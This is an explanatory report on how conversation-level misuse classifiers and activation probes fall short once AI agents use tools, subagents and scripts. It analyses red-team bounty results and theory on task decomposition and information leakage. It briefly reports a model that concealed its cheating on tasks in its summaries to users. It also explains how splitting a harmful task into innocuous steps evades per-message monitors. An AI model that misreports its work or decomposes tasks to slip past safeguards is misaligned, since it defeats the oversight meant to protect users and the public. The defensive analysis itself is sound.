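# How conversation-level safeguards hold up once AI models browse the web and call tools

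## What a conversation safeguard reads and what an agent does

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. The companies that make them forbid some uses, including help with biological weapons, malware and fraud, and enforce those rules partly through automatic checks on the conversation. A conversation-level safeguard is a check that assesses the messages between one user and one model and can block or refuse a request. It suits a product where everything relevant happens in the messages.

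The same models now also work as agents. Software runs the model in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and continues until the task is finished. An agent opens web pages, runs code, writes files and hands parts of its work to other agents. Much of the text this produces never appears in the conversation, so a user could in principle get forbidden help even though no forbidden sentence passes between user and model. The size of this gap in coverage depends first on what text each safeguard receives.

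### The layers of protection in a chat product

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes two usual layers of defence: the model's own safety training and an external monitor, a second system that reads the interaction and flags harm. Providers add a third layer by taking action against accounts.

Safety training teaches the model to refuse. The model can base a refusal on anything in its context, which is all the text it receives as input for its next output. That includes the user's latest message, everything earlier in the conversation and, in an agent, whatever the tools have sent back. But Pramod and colleagues call this layer of protection brittle, because attackers know many ways to get harmful content out of a trained model.

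The monitors in a chat product are mostly classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude, prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once while the conversation continues. When one flags a violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's response or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the response. An input classifier reads the request and an output classifier reads the answer. A newer type, the exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the input that led to it.

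OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. A fast classifier first checks only whether a message touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about where the response falls in a list of threats, and blocks it if the risk is high. For the two larger models in the family, OpenAI also trained classifiers on activations, the numbers inside the network while it generates text. If these classifiers detect a suspicious pattern, they pause the answer on the user's screen until another system has checked the content. Anthropic built something similar for Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model at the time. SC Media reported in June 2026 that the first stage screens activations, the second applies a classifier, and the system blocks cybersecurity requests or sends them to a weaker model.

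Providers look beyond single conversations when deciding whether to act against an account. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, looking for behaviour that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. OpenAI passes accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, who may restrict or ban the account. These methods depend on telling one user from another, which providers often can't do. Many people use a model through another company's product, which calls the provider's programming interface (API). Anthropic lets these companies choose whether to pass on user IDs, and OpenAI offers them an optional identifier field. If a company doesn't send IDs, its many users can look like one account.

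### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent works, and other agents work in much the same way. The agent software adds the user's message to a prompt that already contains instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request for an outside program to do something, such as run a search or list the files in a folder. The software carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user. A single user message can set off hundreds of tool calls, but the user still sees one turn of conversation.

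That closing message is a poor record of what the agent did. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, while the reply may only mention that a file now exists. The reply can also mislead. OpenAI reports on tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks that tempted it to cheat. The model often played down or left out the cheating in its summary for the user, though it had described its actions as cheating in its reasoning.

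In long tasks, the prompt grows with every step and can reach the limit of how much text the model can take in. Codex handles this with compaction, which replaces the prompt, once it passes a certain length, with a shorter list of items that stands in for the earlier steps. One of these items is encrypted. Anyone who then reads only the latest prompt no longer has the early steps, or at least not in unencrypted form.

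An agent can also hand parts of its task to subagents, which are separate model runs. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context and a written brief from the parent agent. The subagent's tool calls and their results stay in its own conversation. Only its final message goes back to the parent, which may summarise that message before the user sees anything. The software keeps subagents' records in separate files but labels their messages with the parent call that started them, so someone can reassemble the full record. Subagents can also start other subagents. For jobs that need dozens or hundreds of agents, Anthropic provides a separate tool that moves the coordination into a script.

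In this report, the transcript is the user's messages and the model's replies, while the trace is the full ordered record of a task, made up of messages, tool calls, tool results and subagents' work. Anthropic's 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens (word fragments) as chats, and that systems with several agents use about fifteen times as many as chats. If the visible exchange in a multi-agent task is about as long as an ordinary chat, more than nine tenths of the text lies outside the transcript. This estimate is loose because token counts can include the same text processed again at each step, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

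### A secret cake recipe

Suppose a provider's policy forbids only the recipe for a bakery's cake. The bakery wants to keep the combination of ingredients, amounts and method secret, but a few ingredients or a remark about the sponge are harmless. A user asks an agent to prepare baking notes for a party of forty and save them to a file.

The agent searches the web and opens some pages. One is an interview in which the baker names a few ingredients. Another is an old newspaper column that gives amounts in ounces for eight people. The agent writes a short script that converts ounces to grams and multiplies by five. It asks one subagent to work out the sponge and another to work out the filling, and each sends back a paragraph. The agent joins the paragraphs, adds the converted amounts, saves the file and replies "Done".

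The whole recipe is now in the file, but the transcript contains only a request for baking notes and one word. An input classifier therefore has little evidence to assess, and an output classifier has none. In a longer version of the story, the user had also decided on the icing in a separate session a week earlier and asked another company's model about the oven. The table shows what four readers, whether people or programs, would see.

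| Text | Reader of the transcript | Reader of single tool calls | Reader of the full trace | Reader of the account's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and "Done" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Web pages | no | one at a time | yes | perhaps, in summary |
| Conversion script | no | yes, on its own | yes | perhaps, in summary |
| Subagents' work | no | call by call | yes | perhaps, in summary |
| Saved file | no | the call that writes it | yes | perhaps, in summary |
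| Last week's session on icing | no | no | no | yes |
| Question to another company's model | no | no | no | no |

A safeguard that reads one tool call at a time sees plenty of text, but nearly all of it is about ordinary baking, and converting ounces to grams is harmless. Only the call that writes the file reveals the task's purpose, and only if the safeguard recognizes the recipe.

An agent can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless without anyone planning to evade a safeguard. Researchers call this kind of splitting decomposition, and attackers do it on purpose. But agents also routinely split tasks to work faster. In Anthropic's research system, for example, the lead agent breaks a query into subtasks and describes them to subagents. A monitor that treated splitting as suspicious would flag a lot of legitimate work.

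Software for building agents can leave the same gap. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes guardrails, which are automatic checks a developer can add. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool guardrails only on the tools to which the developer attaches them. In the cake task, the input check gets the request and the output check gets "Done", but nothing checks the file unless the developer has put a guardrail on the tool that writes it. OpenAI warns developers about this and advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the effect.

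But those are optional checks in customers' own software, and they don't show that the provider sees equally little. Codex sends the earlier messages and tool calls back to the server with every new request, so a classifier on the server could read them all. The gap depends on what companies run their classifiers on and how much of that activity they link together. OpenAI also argues that long tasks should favour the defender. It reasons that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and if each turn needs its own jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards), the attacker's effort rises steeply while the quality of the work drops. That is a good argument when most turns look harmful, but in the cake task hardly any do, so the attacker needs almost no jailbreaks.

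### Four places outside the transcript

Retrieved documents are the simplest case. A web page enters the task as a tool result, written by neither the user nor the model. A classifier that checks only the user's words and the model's replies therefore misses text that the model reads.

When an agent works through code and files, even the model may never read the content. Anthropic and OpenAI both let a model write a script that calls tools by itself. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the results of those calls go to the running script, and only the script's final output enters the model's context. This reduces how much the model has to read. In Anthropic's example, a script checks the expenses of twenty employees and returns a few lines, where the model would otherwise have had to take in hundreds of kilobytes. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes much the same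 design. If the cake agent worked this way, the quantities could pass from the newspaper column through the script into the file without entering the model's context. Safety training, the layer with access to the most content, would then have nothing to act on. The calls are still recorded, and both companies' systems label each one with the script that made it, so a reader of the trace can follow them.

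A subagent's context has the opposite defect. The model reads all of it, but it covers only part of the task. If the task is to make a cake, the subagent that works on the filling gets a brief about filling and perhaps a few pages on cream. It sees nothing about the sponge, so its refusal training can't take the sponge into account.

The last place is other sessions and other models. Providers often can't compare sessions because they have promised not to store them. Under zero data retention, an arrangement some business customers choose, the provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole history with each request partly to support those customers. The provider can therefore read a long task as it passes through, but has no stored text from earlier sessions to compare it with. Users can also switch models easily, sometimes through an option the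 provider offers. OpenAI lets users of GPT-5.6 retry prompts on a less capable model when the safeguards get in the way. This sensibly helps people with harmless questions, but it also means that one piece of work may be spread over several models with different safeguards. And no provider sees what a user asks a competitor's model, or a freely downloadable one on the user's own computer.

### Three problems that people run together

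People discussing agent safety mix up three problems and often quote evidence about one as evidence about another. The subject here is misuse, in which the user wants the harmful result, like the user in the cake story who is after the recipe. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a page or tool result that turn the agent against its user. A baking blog might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's address book to a stranger. In the third, nobody asks for anything bad and the agent misbehaves on its own, for example by breaking into the bakery's password-protected site because that's the fastest way to finish the notes.

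*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, makes the same distinctions. Earlier tests mostly examined whether an agent would damage its user's files or money, or whether text on the screen could manipulate it. The phone study examines whether an agent should refuse a goal the user has stated. Companies also test these problems separately, and progress on them is uneven. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model improved on its predecessor especially in resisting prompt injection. In cyber-related tests of Anthropic's coding agent, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones.

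OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.79% success rate against injected instructions, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is impressive, but it is almost no evidence of how well safeguards work when the user wants harmful information, because the agent is then faithfully following its user's instructions. Asking the user to approve risky steps has the same limitation. It helps against injection and against an agent that oversteps, but a user who is misusing the agent will happily approve. A check by someone else, or by a fixed policy, could still work.

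OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring, which looks for agents misbehaving on their own, on all tool-using work that Astra does for outside customers. The company says the compute cost is significant, but this suggests that at least a large company can afford to monitor tool use at scale. But the monitor may not flag an agent that is obeying a malicious user.

Some researchers prefer to treat the problems together. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, draws its categories from work on both jailbreaks and prompt injection, and measures harm by what the agent does. Pramod and colleagues argue more directly that a monitor should judge the agent's actions, because harm happens only when the agent acts, wherever the danger comes from. They compared monitors by AUC, roughly the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful trace as more suspicious than a random harmless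 one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that judged actions scored 0.95 on decomposition and 0.99 on injection, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on injection. One design may well work against both threats, but each threat still needs its own test, and in the misuse test the user has to be the adversary.

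## How well conversation classifiers work in chat

The best evidence on chat safeguards comes from tests in which users try to break them. Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the latest round it has described in detail, about 198,000 attempts produced one serious breach. This is a strong result for chat and a baseline for evaluating agents.

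### Training from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. In one of the company's examples, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. A language model then writes many synthetic conversations, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them. Synthetic data is useful because ordinary chat logs would contain few real requests for weapons help, and because the company can generate new data if the rules change.

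The first version used an input classifier and an output classifier, which checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. In the first big test, according to Anthropic's description, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, participants received ten forbidden questions and tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all of them in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and none succeeded. A method that worked on all ten questions would have counted as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic worries most about these because someone trying to build a weapon has many questions, and one such method would work for all of them.

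But that prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledged. Anthropic then built a lighter version, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. This version increased computing by 23.7% and refusals by a small amount. In a later bug bounty, which paid people for finding weaknesses, participants found one universal jailbreak.

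### Reading the answer together with the question

In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first attacked the older system again and found that its main weakness was using separate classifiers for the input and the output. Each could look harmless on its own, even when reading the two together revealed a harmful exchange.

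A single exchange classifier replaced the pair. It first judges the user's message alone. Then, as the model writes, it judges the new tokens in batches, in the context of the whole conversation. It stores its earlier computation and adds to it, because processing the conversation from the start each time would be very slow. It still used about 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model now had to process the answers.

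The attacks on the older system also left the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody may find one that does little damage to the model's abilities.

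To reduce the computing required, Anthropic arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger one that makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't affect the user, so the small classifier can be oversensitive. The new system used less than a fifth as much computing as the exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model, which by itself cut computing to a third.

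### Probes on the model's activations

The final system puts something much cheaper than a second language model at the first stage. A linear probe takes the numbers that make up the model's activations at a token, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's raw score is

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

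and its estimate of the probability of harm is

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 4 becomes about 0.98. Training finds values of w and b that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer of the model as the probe's input, because probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

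Scores for single tokens jump around, so during training the researchers averaged them over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 after fifteen tokens that each scored −4. On its own, that token would look almost certainly harmful. But the average over all sixteen is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 4%, so the probe doesn't react. It reacts only when the evidence persists for several tokens. In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

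Training is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token before the rest of the exchange exists. If two conversations open with the same innocent paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 0.5 on that paragraph. The researchers therefore weight each position's error in proportion to e^(z̄ₜ/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. This gives almost no weight to the innocent opening of a harmful exchange and a lot of weight to a confident false alarm in a harmless one.

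*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by the same group (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), found that linear probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model, with virtually no extra computing. In an example from the 2026 paper, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

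On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

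### What the human attackers achieved

The red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) got access to the guarded model and eight target questions about weapons. They had to find one strategy that made the model answer all eight in detail. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

Language models graded the answers. For each question, Anthropic collected answers from a model without safeguards and had a language model turn them into a rubric, a list of the key information a good answer contains. Other model calls then checked the attacker's answer against the rubric. Sharma and colleagues instructed the grader to assess how many topics the answer covers, whether it uses technical terms in the right context and whether it offers concrete steps. An answer passes if it earns at least half the unguarded model's score. An attack that passes on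 more than five of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

The table gives the results for the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. Costs are relative to the older system.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
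| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the older system got it to answer all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to develop. One attack did the same to the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme got either of the two later systems to answer all eight. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover.

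The evidence for the ranking at the bottom of the table is weak. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield one or two vulnerabilities, so finding one is little evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. The evidence for judging question and answer together is stronger. The three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. Even this comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions between rounds, and the classifiers guarded different models.

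The clear gain is that the final system needs far less computing, about 40 times less than the exchange classifier and almost 30 times less than the older pair. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model.

The evidence on refusals is less clear. Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. The company calls this an 87% drop from the 2025 version's 0.38%. But Anthropic's rebuilt copy of that older system refused only 0.073%, and the cascade, the final system's immediate predecessor, refused 0.036%, so the final system is slightly worse than the cascade. At one in 2,000, few chat users will ever see a false alarm, but false alarms add up when an agent takes hundreds of steps.

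These numbers apply only when the classifier is running. Cunningham and colleagues mention that some infrastructure bugs worked as jailbreaks, which classifier training would not fix. A larger gap came to light in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the gap had lasted 11 months, according to Anthropic's own risk report. Whether anyone misused those chats is a separate question, but a rate of five vulnerabilities per million attempts does not apply to traffic that the classifier never processes.

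### Automated attackers

Hours of human effort are becoming a poor measure of how hard a classifier is to break. Cunningham and colleagues noted that experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The UK AI Security Institute then developed a fully automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and against the input classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The attack required no feedback except whether the system had blocked each input.

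Anthropic has since automated the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all its bounty participants combined, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that it succeeded in October. The company compared its system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs of question and classifier and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. According to *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), the system is called Anvil and uses Claude both to search for jailbreaks and to design better safeguards.

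This result compares two attackers and doesn't measure how often the classifiers fail. The best human answer to a hard question may have been poor, and beating a poor answer proves little about the danger. But if a machine can outdo months of bounty work in two days, then 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak is much weaker evidence of safety than it was in January. Defenders benefit first, since Anthropic can test each new classifier this way before release. Outsiders with a strong model and enough money could presumably build something similar, though Anthropic's account restrictions would hinder them.

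### Tests at other companies

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes, which read only the input, performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that sent 8% of cases to Flash made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has deployed similar probes in its public Gemini products.

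Probes trained on short prompts still did badly on long ones, where a harmful passage may be a tiny part of the text. Taking the highest score anywhere in the text, instead of averaging over all of it, helped. But nothing the team tried did much against attackers who adapt to the defence. Part of the difference from Anthropic's results may come from the subject. Requests for help with a cyberattack look very much like requests from security professionals, whereas few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent.

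Reflection AI, a smaller model developer, tested a probe on its Beam model in November 2026. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) replayed attacks that an automated red-teamer had made against Beam. The attacks succeeded 8.27% of the time without the probe, and 0.56% of the time if those the probe flagged by the end of the response are counted as blocked. The red-teamer had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt as Anthropic's bounty hunters could. Even so, for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, the probe failed to flag at least one successful attack.

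Alfano and colleagues compare the designs of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's probes, and point out that all three companies train them with coarse labels. OpenAI and Anthropic use one label per turn, and Google uses one per conversation. This makes it hard to tell whether a probe has detected harmful help or is still responding to a harmful request that the model refused.

### The target was a written answer

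Anthropic's red-teamers had to extract text. That is a reasonable target for weapons of mass destruction, because the company mainly fears that the model will pass on knowledge, and a rubric can measure how much of it an answer contains. The target fits agents badly, because a grader that checked the cake agent's "Done" against a rubric would award no points, and the test would count as a success for the safeguard whatever the agent had done.

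The rule about passing on most of the eight questions has a similar limitation. It rewards attackers for finding one trick that gets answers to many forbidden questions, but someone with an agent may not need a trick. The counts of 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities don't measure how often that happens, because nobody in those rounds was trying to get a task carried out over many tool calls.

The data also differ in length. Cunningham and colleagues cut the recorded conversations at 20,000 tokens for their comparison of probes and classifiers. The agent tasks in Reflection AI's data have a median length of about 19,000 tokens, so nearly half exceed that cutoff, and the longest has 221,000. In that data, both probes and language models were worse at detecting a harmful passage when more text preceded it, although the longer tasks also differed in content.

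Alfano and colleagues also directly compared performance on single requests and agent work. They tested their probe and Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a classifier. They calibrated both on the same agent tasks and kept the resulting thresholds fixed. On 1,000 harmful single requests, the probe caught 78.7% and Kimi 75.5%, but Kimi raised about half as many false alarms. On harmful passages inside agent tasks, the probe caught 93.1% and Kimi 72.7%. The probe had an advantage there because it had trained on tasks of the same kind. Still, anyone choosing between them on the single-request results would probably have picked Kimi, which was the worse monitor for agents.

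The newer designs could also work outside chat. An exchange classifier could take tool calls as part of its input, and a probe can score the tokens in a tool call like any others as the model writes them. Both would need training examples in which the harm comes from the agent's actions. Even then, a probe would miss whatever a script handles outside the model's context. After attempts to use Claude for espionage, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) concluded that stopping such campaigns takes "more than blocking individual AI outputs". The company aims to have an automated system investigating patterns across many users by January 2027, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

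## What theory says about judging each part separately

A filter that judges each message separately can't stop someone from reaching a forbidden goal through messages it permits. This is nearly true by definition, and the proofs are short. For agents, the important questions are what the proofs assume and how much a defender gains when an assumption fails.

### Permitted parts, forbidden whole

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a filter as a function that takes a string of text x and compares it with P, the set of all strings the provider permits:

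f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise a permitted replacement x′

The filter passes permitted text unchanged and replaces anything else with something harmless, such as a refusal. Its only input is the text, so it receives no other messages, no earlier sessions and no information about what the user will do with it.

Now take a forbidden text w, such as the bakery's full recipe. It consists of expressions e₁ to eₙ and a structure S, which is the knowledge of how they fit together:

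w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

If every expression is in P and the user asks for each in a separate context, the filter passes them all, and the user supplies S. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. They note that Isaac Asimov described the same loophole in his laws of robotics, where several robots each do something innocent and together poison a human. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the classifier already applies its rule correctly. The provider could remove some expressions from P, but harmless texts require them too.

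*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) makes the point with a minimal example. If two capabilities produce something forbidden together but not alone, two agents that hold one each are safe individually but unsafe as a pair. Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. The more useful finding is that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks, taken from two public collections of multi-tool work, included a step that needed several capabilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so combining capabilities is no more a sign of misuse than splitting a task into parts.

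Spera also states that recognising a minimal dangerous combination is coNP-complete, which would make it intractable in general, but this looks wrong. One can test a combination by working out everything that follows from it, then repeating this with each member removed in turn, and Spera's own algorithm does each of these computations quickly. Listing every dangerous combination may still be infeasible, because there can be exponentially many. But a defender who had all the parts and all the rules could easily check whether the parts add up to something forbidden. In practice, nobody has a complete list of rules, even for a task as simple as baking a cake, and a filter that checks single messages doesn't have all the parts.

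### What the impossibility results cover

*LLM Censorship* makes two other arguments that are easy to confuse with the one about mosaics. One uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a forbidden way. So no filter can recognise all malware. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a filter that fails on some very strange program may still do well on the programs people actually write.

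The other argument is that if a model can apply any reversible transformation the user specifies, such as a cipher, any harmless-looking answer might be a forbidden one in disguise. A filter that reads only the answer, and must also block disguised versions of forbidden text, can then be consistent only by permitting everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model carries out the transformation without errors and that the filter doesn't know about it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply to methods that also take the input into account, such as exchange classifiers. They also leave out probes and other methods that use the model's activations. They doubt that those methods can offer guarantees, though a safeguard can be useful without one.

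The mosaic argument still applies to exchange classifiers and probes if each part of the task has its own context, but it is weak when one context contains the whole task, as is often the case with an agent.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove a different limit. For some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof hides an instruction inside a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computing to solve, which the model can do but the filter can't. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived. The result is a reason to be cautious about relying on fast filters, but it adds little to the case about splitting, where no single message needs to contain a hidden instruction.

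All of these are worst-case results. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) say this more plainly in *Position*, a later version of the 2023 paper. They leave open what a defence could achieve against adversaries with limited abilities, and they question whether the field wants guarantees or would settle for good test results. A provider that aims to stop most misuse can accept that some will provably get through.

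### An adversary who infers the answer

Real users often end up only partly informed, but the mosaic argument considers only whether the user ends up with the forbidden text. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures forbidden knowledge instead of forbidden text.

Theoretical work distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular kind of output, and scores 1 if the model does and 0 if it doesn't. Most jailbreak tests score attacks this way. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care what the model writes along the way.

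Let p₀ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before talking to the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leaked information is

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The formula multiplies the adversary's final confidence in the right answer by the logarithm of the factor by which that confidence has grown. Multiplying by the final confidence distinguishes a rise from 10% to 90% from a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, which have the same ratio. With base-2 logarithms, the formula gives 2.85 bits for the first rise and 0.03 bits for the second.

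Suppose a rival baker thinks there's a 10% chance that the secret ingredient is cardamom, which it is. After asking some harmless questions about spices and sponge cake, the rival is 90% sure. A test that counts forbidden outputs would find none, even though 2.85 bits of information have leaked.

Glukhov and colleagues add up the leakage for each forbidden answer if a question has several, and average over the model's possible replies if those vary. They don't count growing confidence in a wrong answer as leakage, such as when the bakery's rival wrongly becomes surer that the recipe includes nutmeg.

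### A limit on leakage and its price

A defence against this adversary must meet a condition with two numbers, the number of questions k and the leakage limit ε:

the largest expected leakage, over all adversaries considered and all sets of k questions, ≤ ε

So even the best-placed adversary, asking the k most revealing questions, must gain no more than ε on average. Nobody can check every set of questions, so Glukhov and colleagues start from a defence that limits the leakage from each single answer to ε, and prove that

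leakage from k questions ≤ kε + D

The term D measures how much the answers depend on one another, given what the adversary is trying to learn. If the answers don't depend on one another in this way, D is zero and the limit for k questions is k times the limit for one. The proof assumes a defence without memory, because a user can open a new context for every question.

If a provider will tolerate one bit of leakage over 100 questions, and D is zero, limiting each answer to 0.01 bits is enough. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) shows that an attacker needs at least log(1/δ) / I queries to reach an error rate δ, where I is the information leaked per query. Halving the leak therefore doubles the minimum number of queries. At 0.01 bits per query and a 1% error rate, the attacker needs at least 665 queries. Typing that many would take a person a long time, but an agent could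 send them in an afternoon.

Glukhov and colleagues also construct a defence that meets the condition. It gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. If L is the most that any single answer could leak, they set

t = ε / L, or 1 if that is smaller

The more an answer could leak compared with the limit, the less often the user gets a real one. If blanks are worthless to honest users, the model's usefulness also falls to a fraction t of what it was. With a limit of 0.01 bits and a worst case of 0.5 bits, t is 2%, so honest users get a blank 98% of the time wherever the defence is active, which is too often for any company to sell the model.

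A less crude defence could do better, but only up to a point. Glukhov and colleagues measure usefulness as the information an honest user gains from a reply, and prove that

usefulness ≤ ε + the minimum of (H + G)

H measures how uncertain someone would still be about the answer to the honest question if they knew the answer to a forbidden one. G measures how much the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question. The minimum runs over all forbidden questions and all adversaries considered. If the forbidden answer would also answer the honest question, the provider can't say much about either.

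A customer who asks when the bakery opens loses nothing, because the recipe doesn't contain the opening hours. But if a home baker asks why the sponge stays moist, and the secret recipe fully explains it, then H is zero. Unless the reply can also point towards wrong recipes, the home baker can learn almost nothing beyond ε. People whose honest work overlaps with the forbidden subject, such as virologists and security researchers, therefore lose useful answers.

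Providers can't apply these formulas directly, because calculating L requires knowing what every possible adversary already believes. Glukhov and colleagues hope for a development like the one in data privacy. Researchers there learned that removing names from a dataset didn't protect people, because others could identify them by combining records. The field then adopted differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect a published result. None of the chat classifiers described earlier sets a comparable limit on what a user can learn over many questions.

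### False alarms in long tasks

Judging steps separately also causes trouble for honest users. Let f be the chance that a filter flags an ordinary step. The step passes with probability 1 − f, and if the filter's decisions are independent, n steps all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one flag is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the parts of a harmful task look exactly like ordinary steps, the same formula applies to them. The table uses f = 0.05%, the rate for Anthropic's latest *Constitutional Classifiers* on chat traffic, so this value is only illustrative for agent steps.

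| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 7 | 0.35% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 92% |

Under these assumptions, the chance that the filter raises an alarm depends only on the length of the task. A harmful task in seven parts gets through more than 99% of the time, while an honest task of 1,000 steps has a 39% chance of setting off an alarm.

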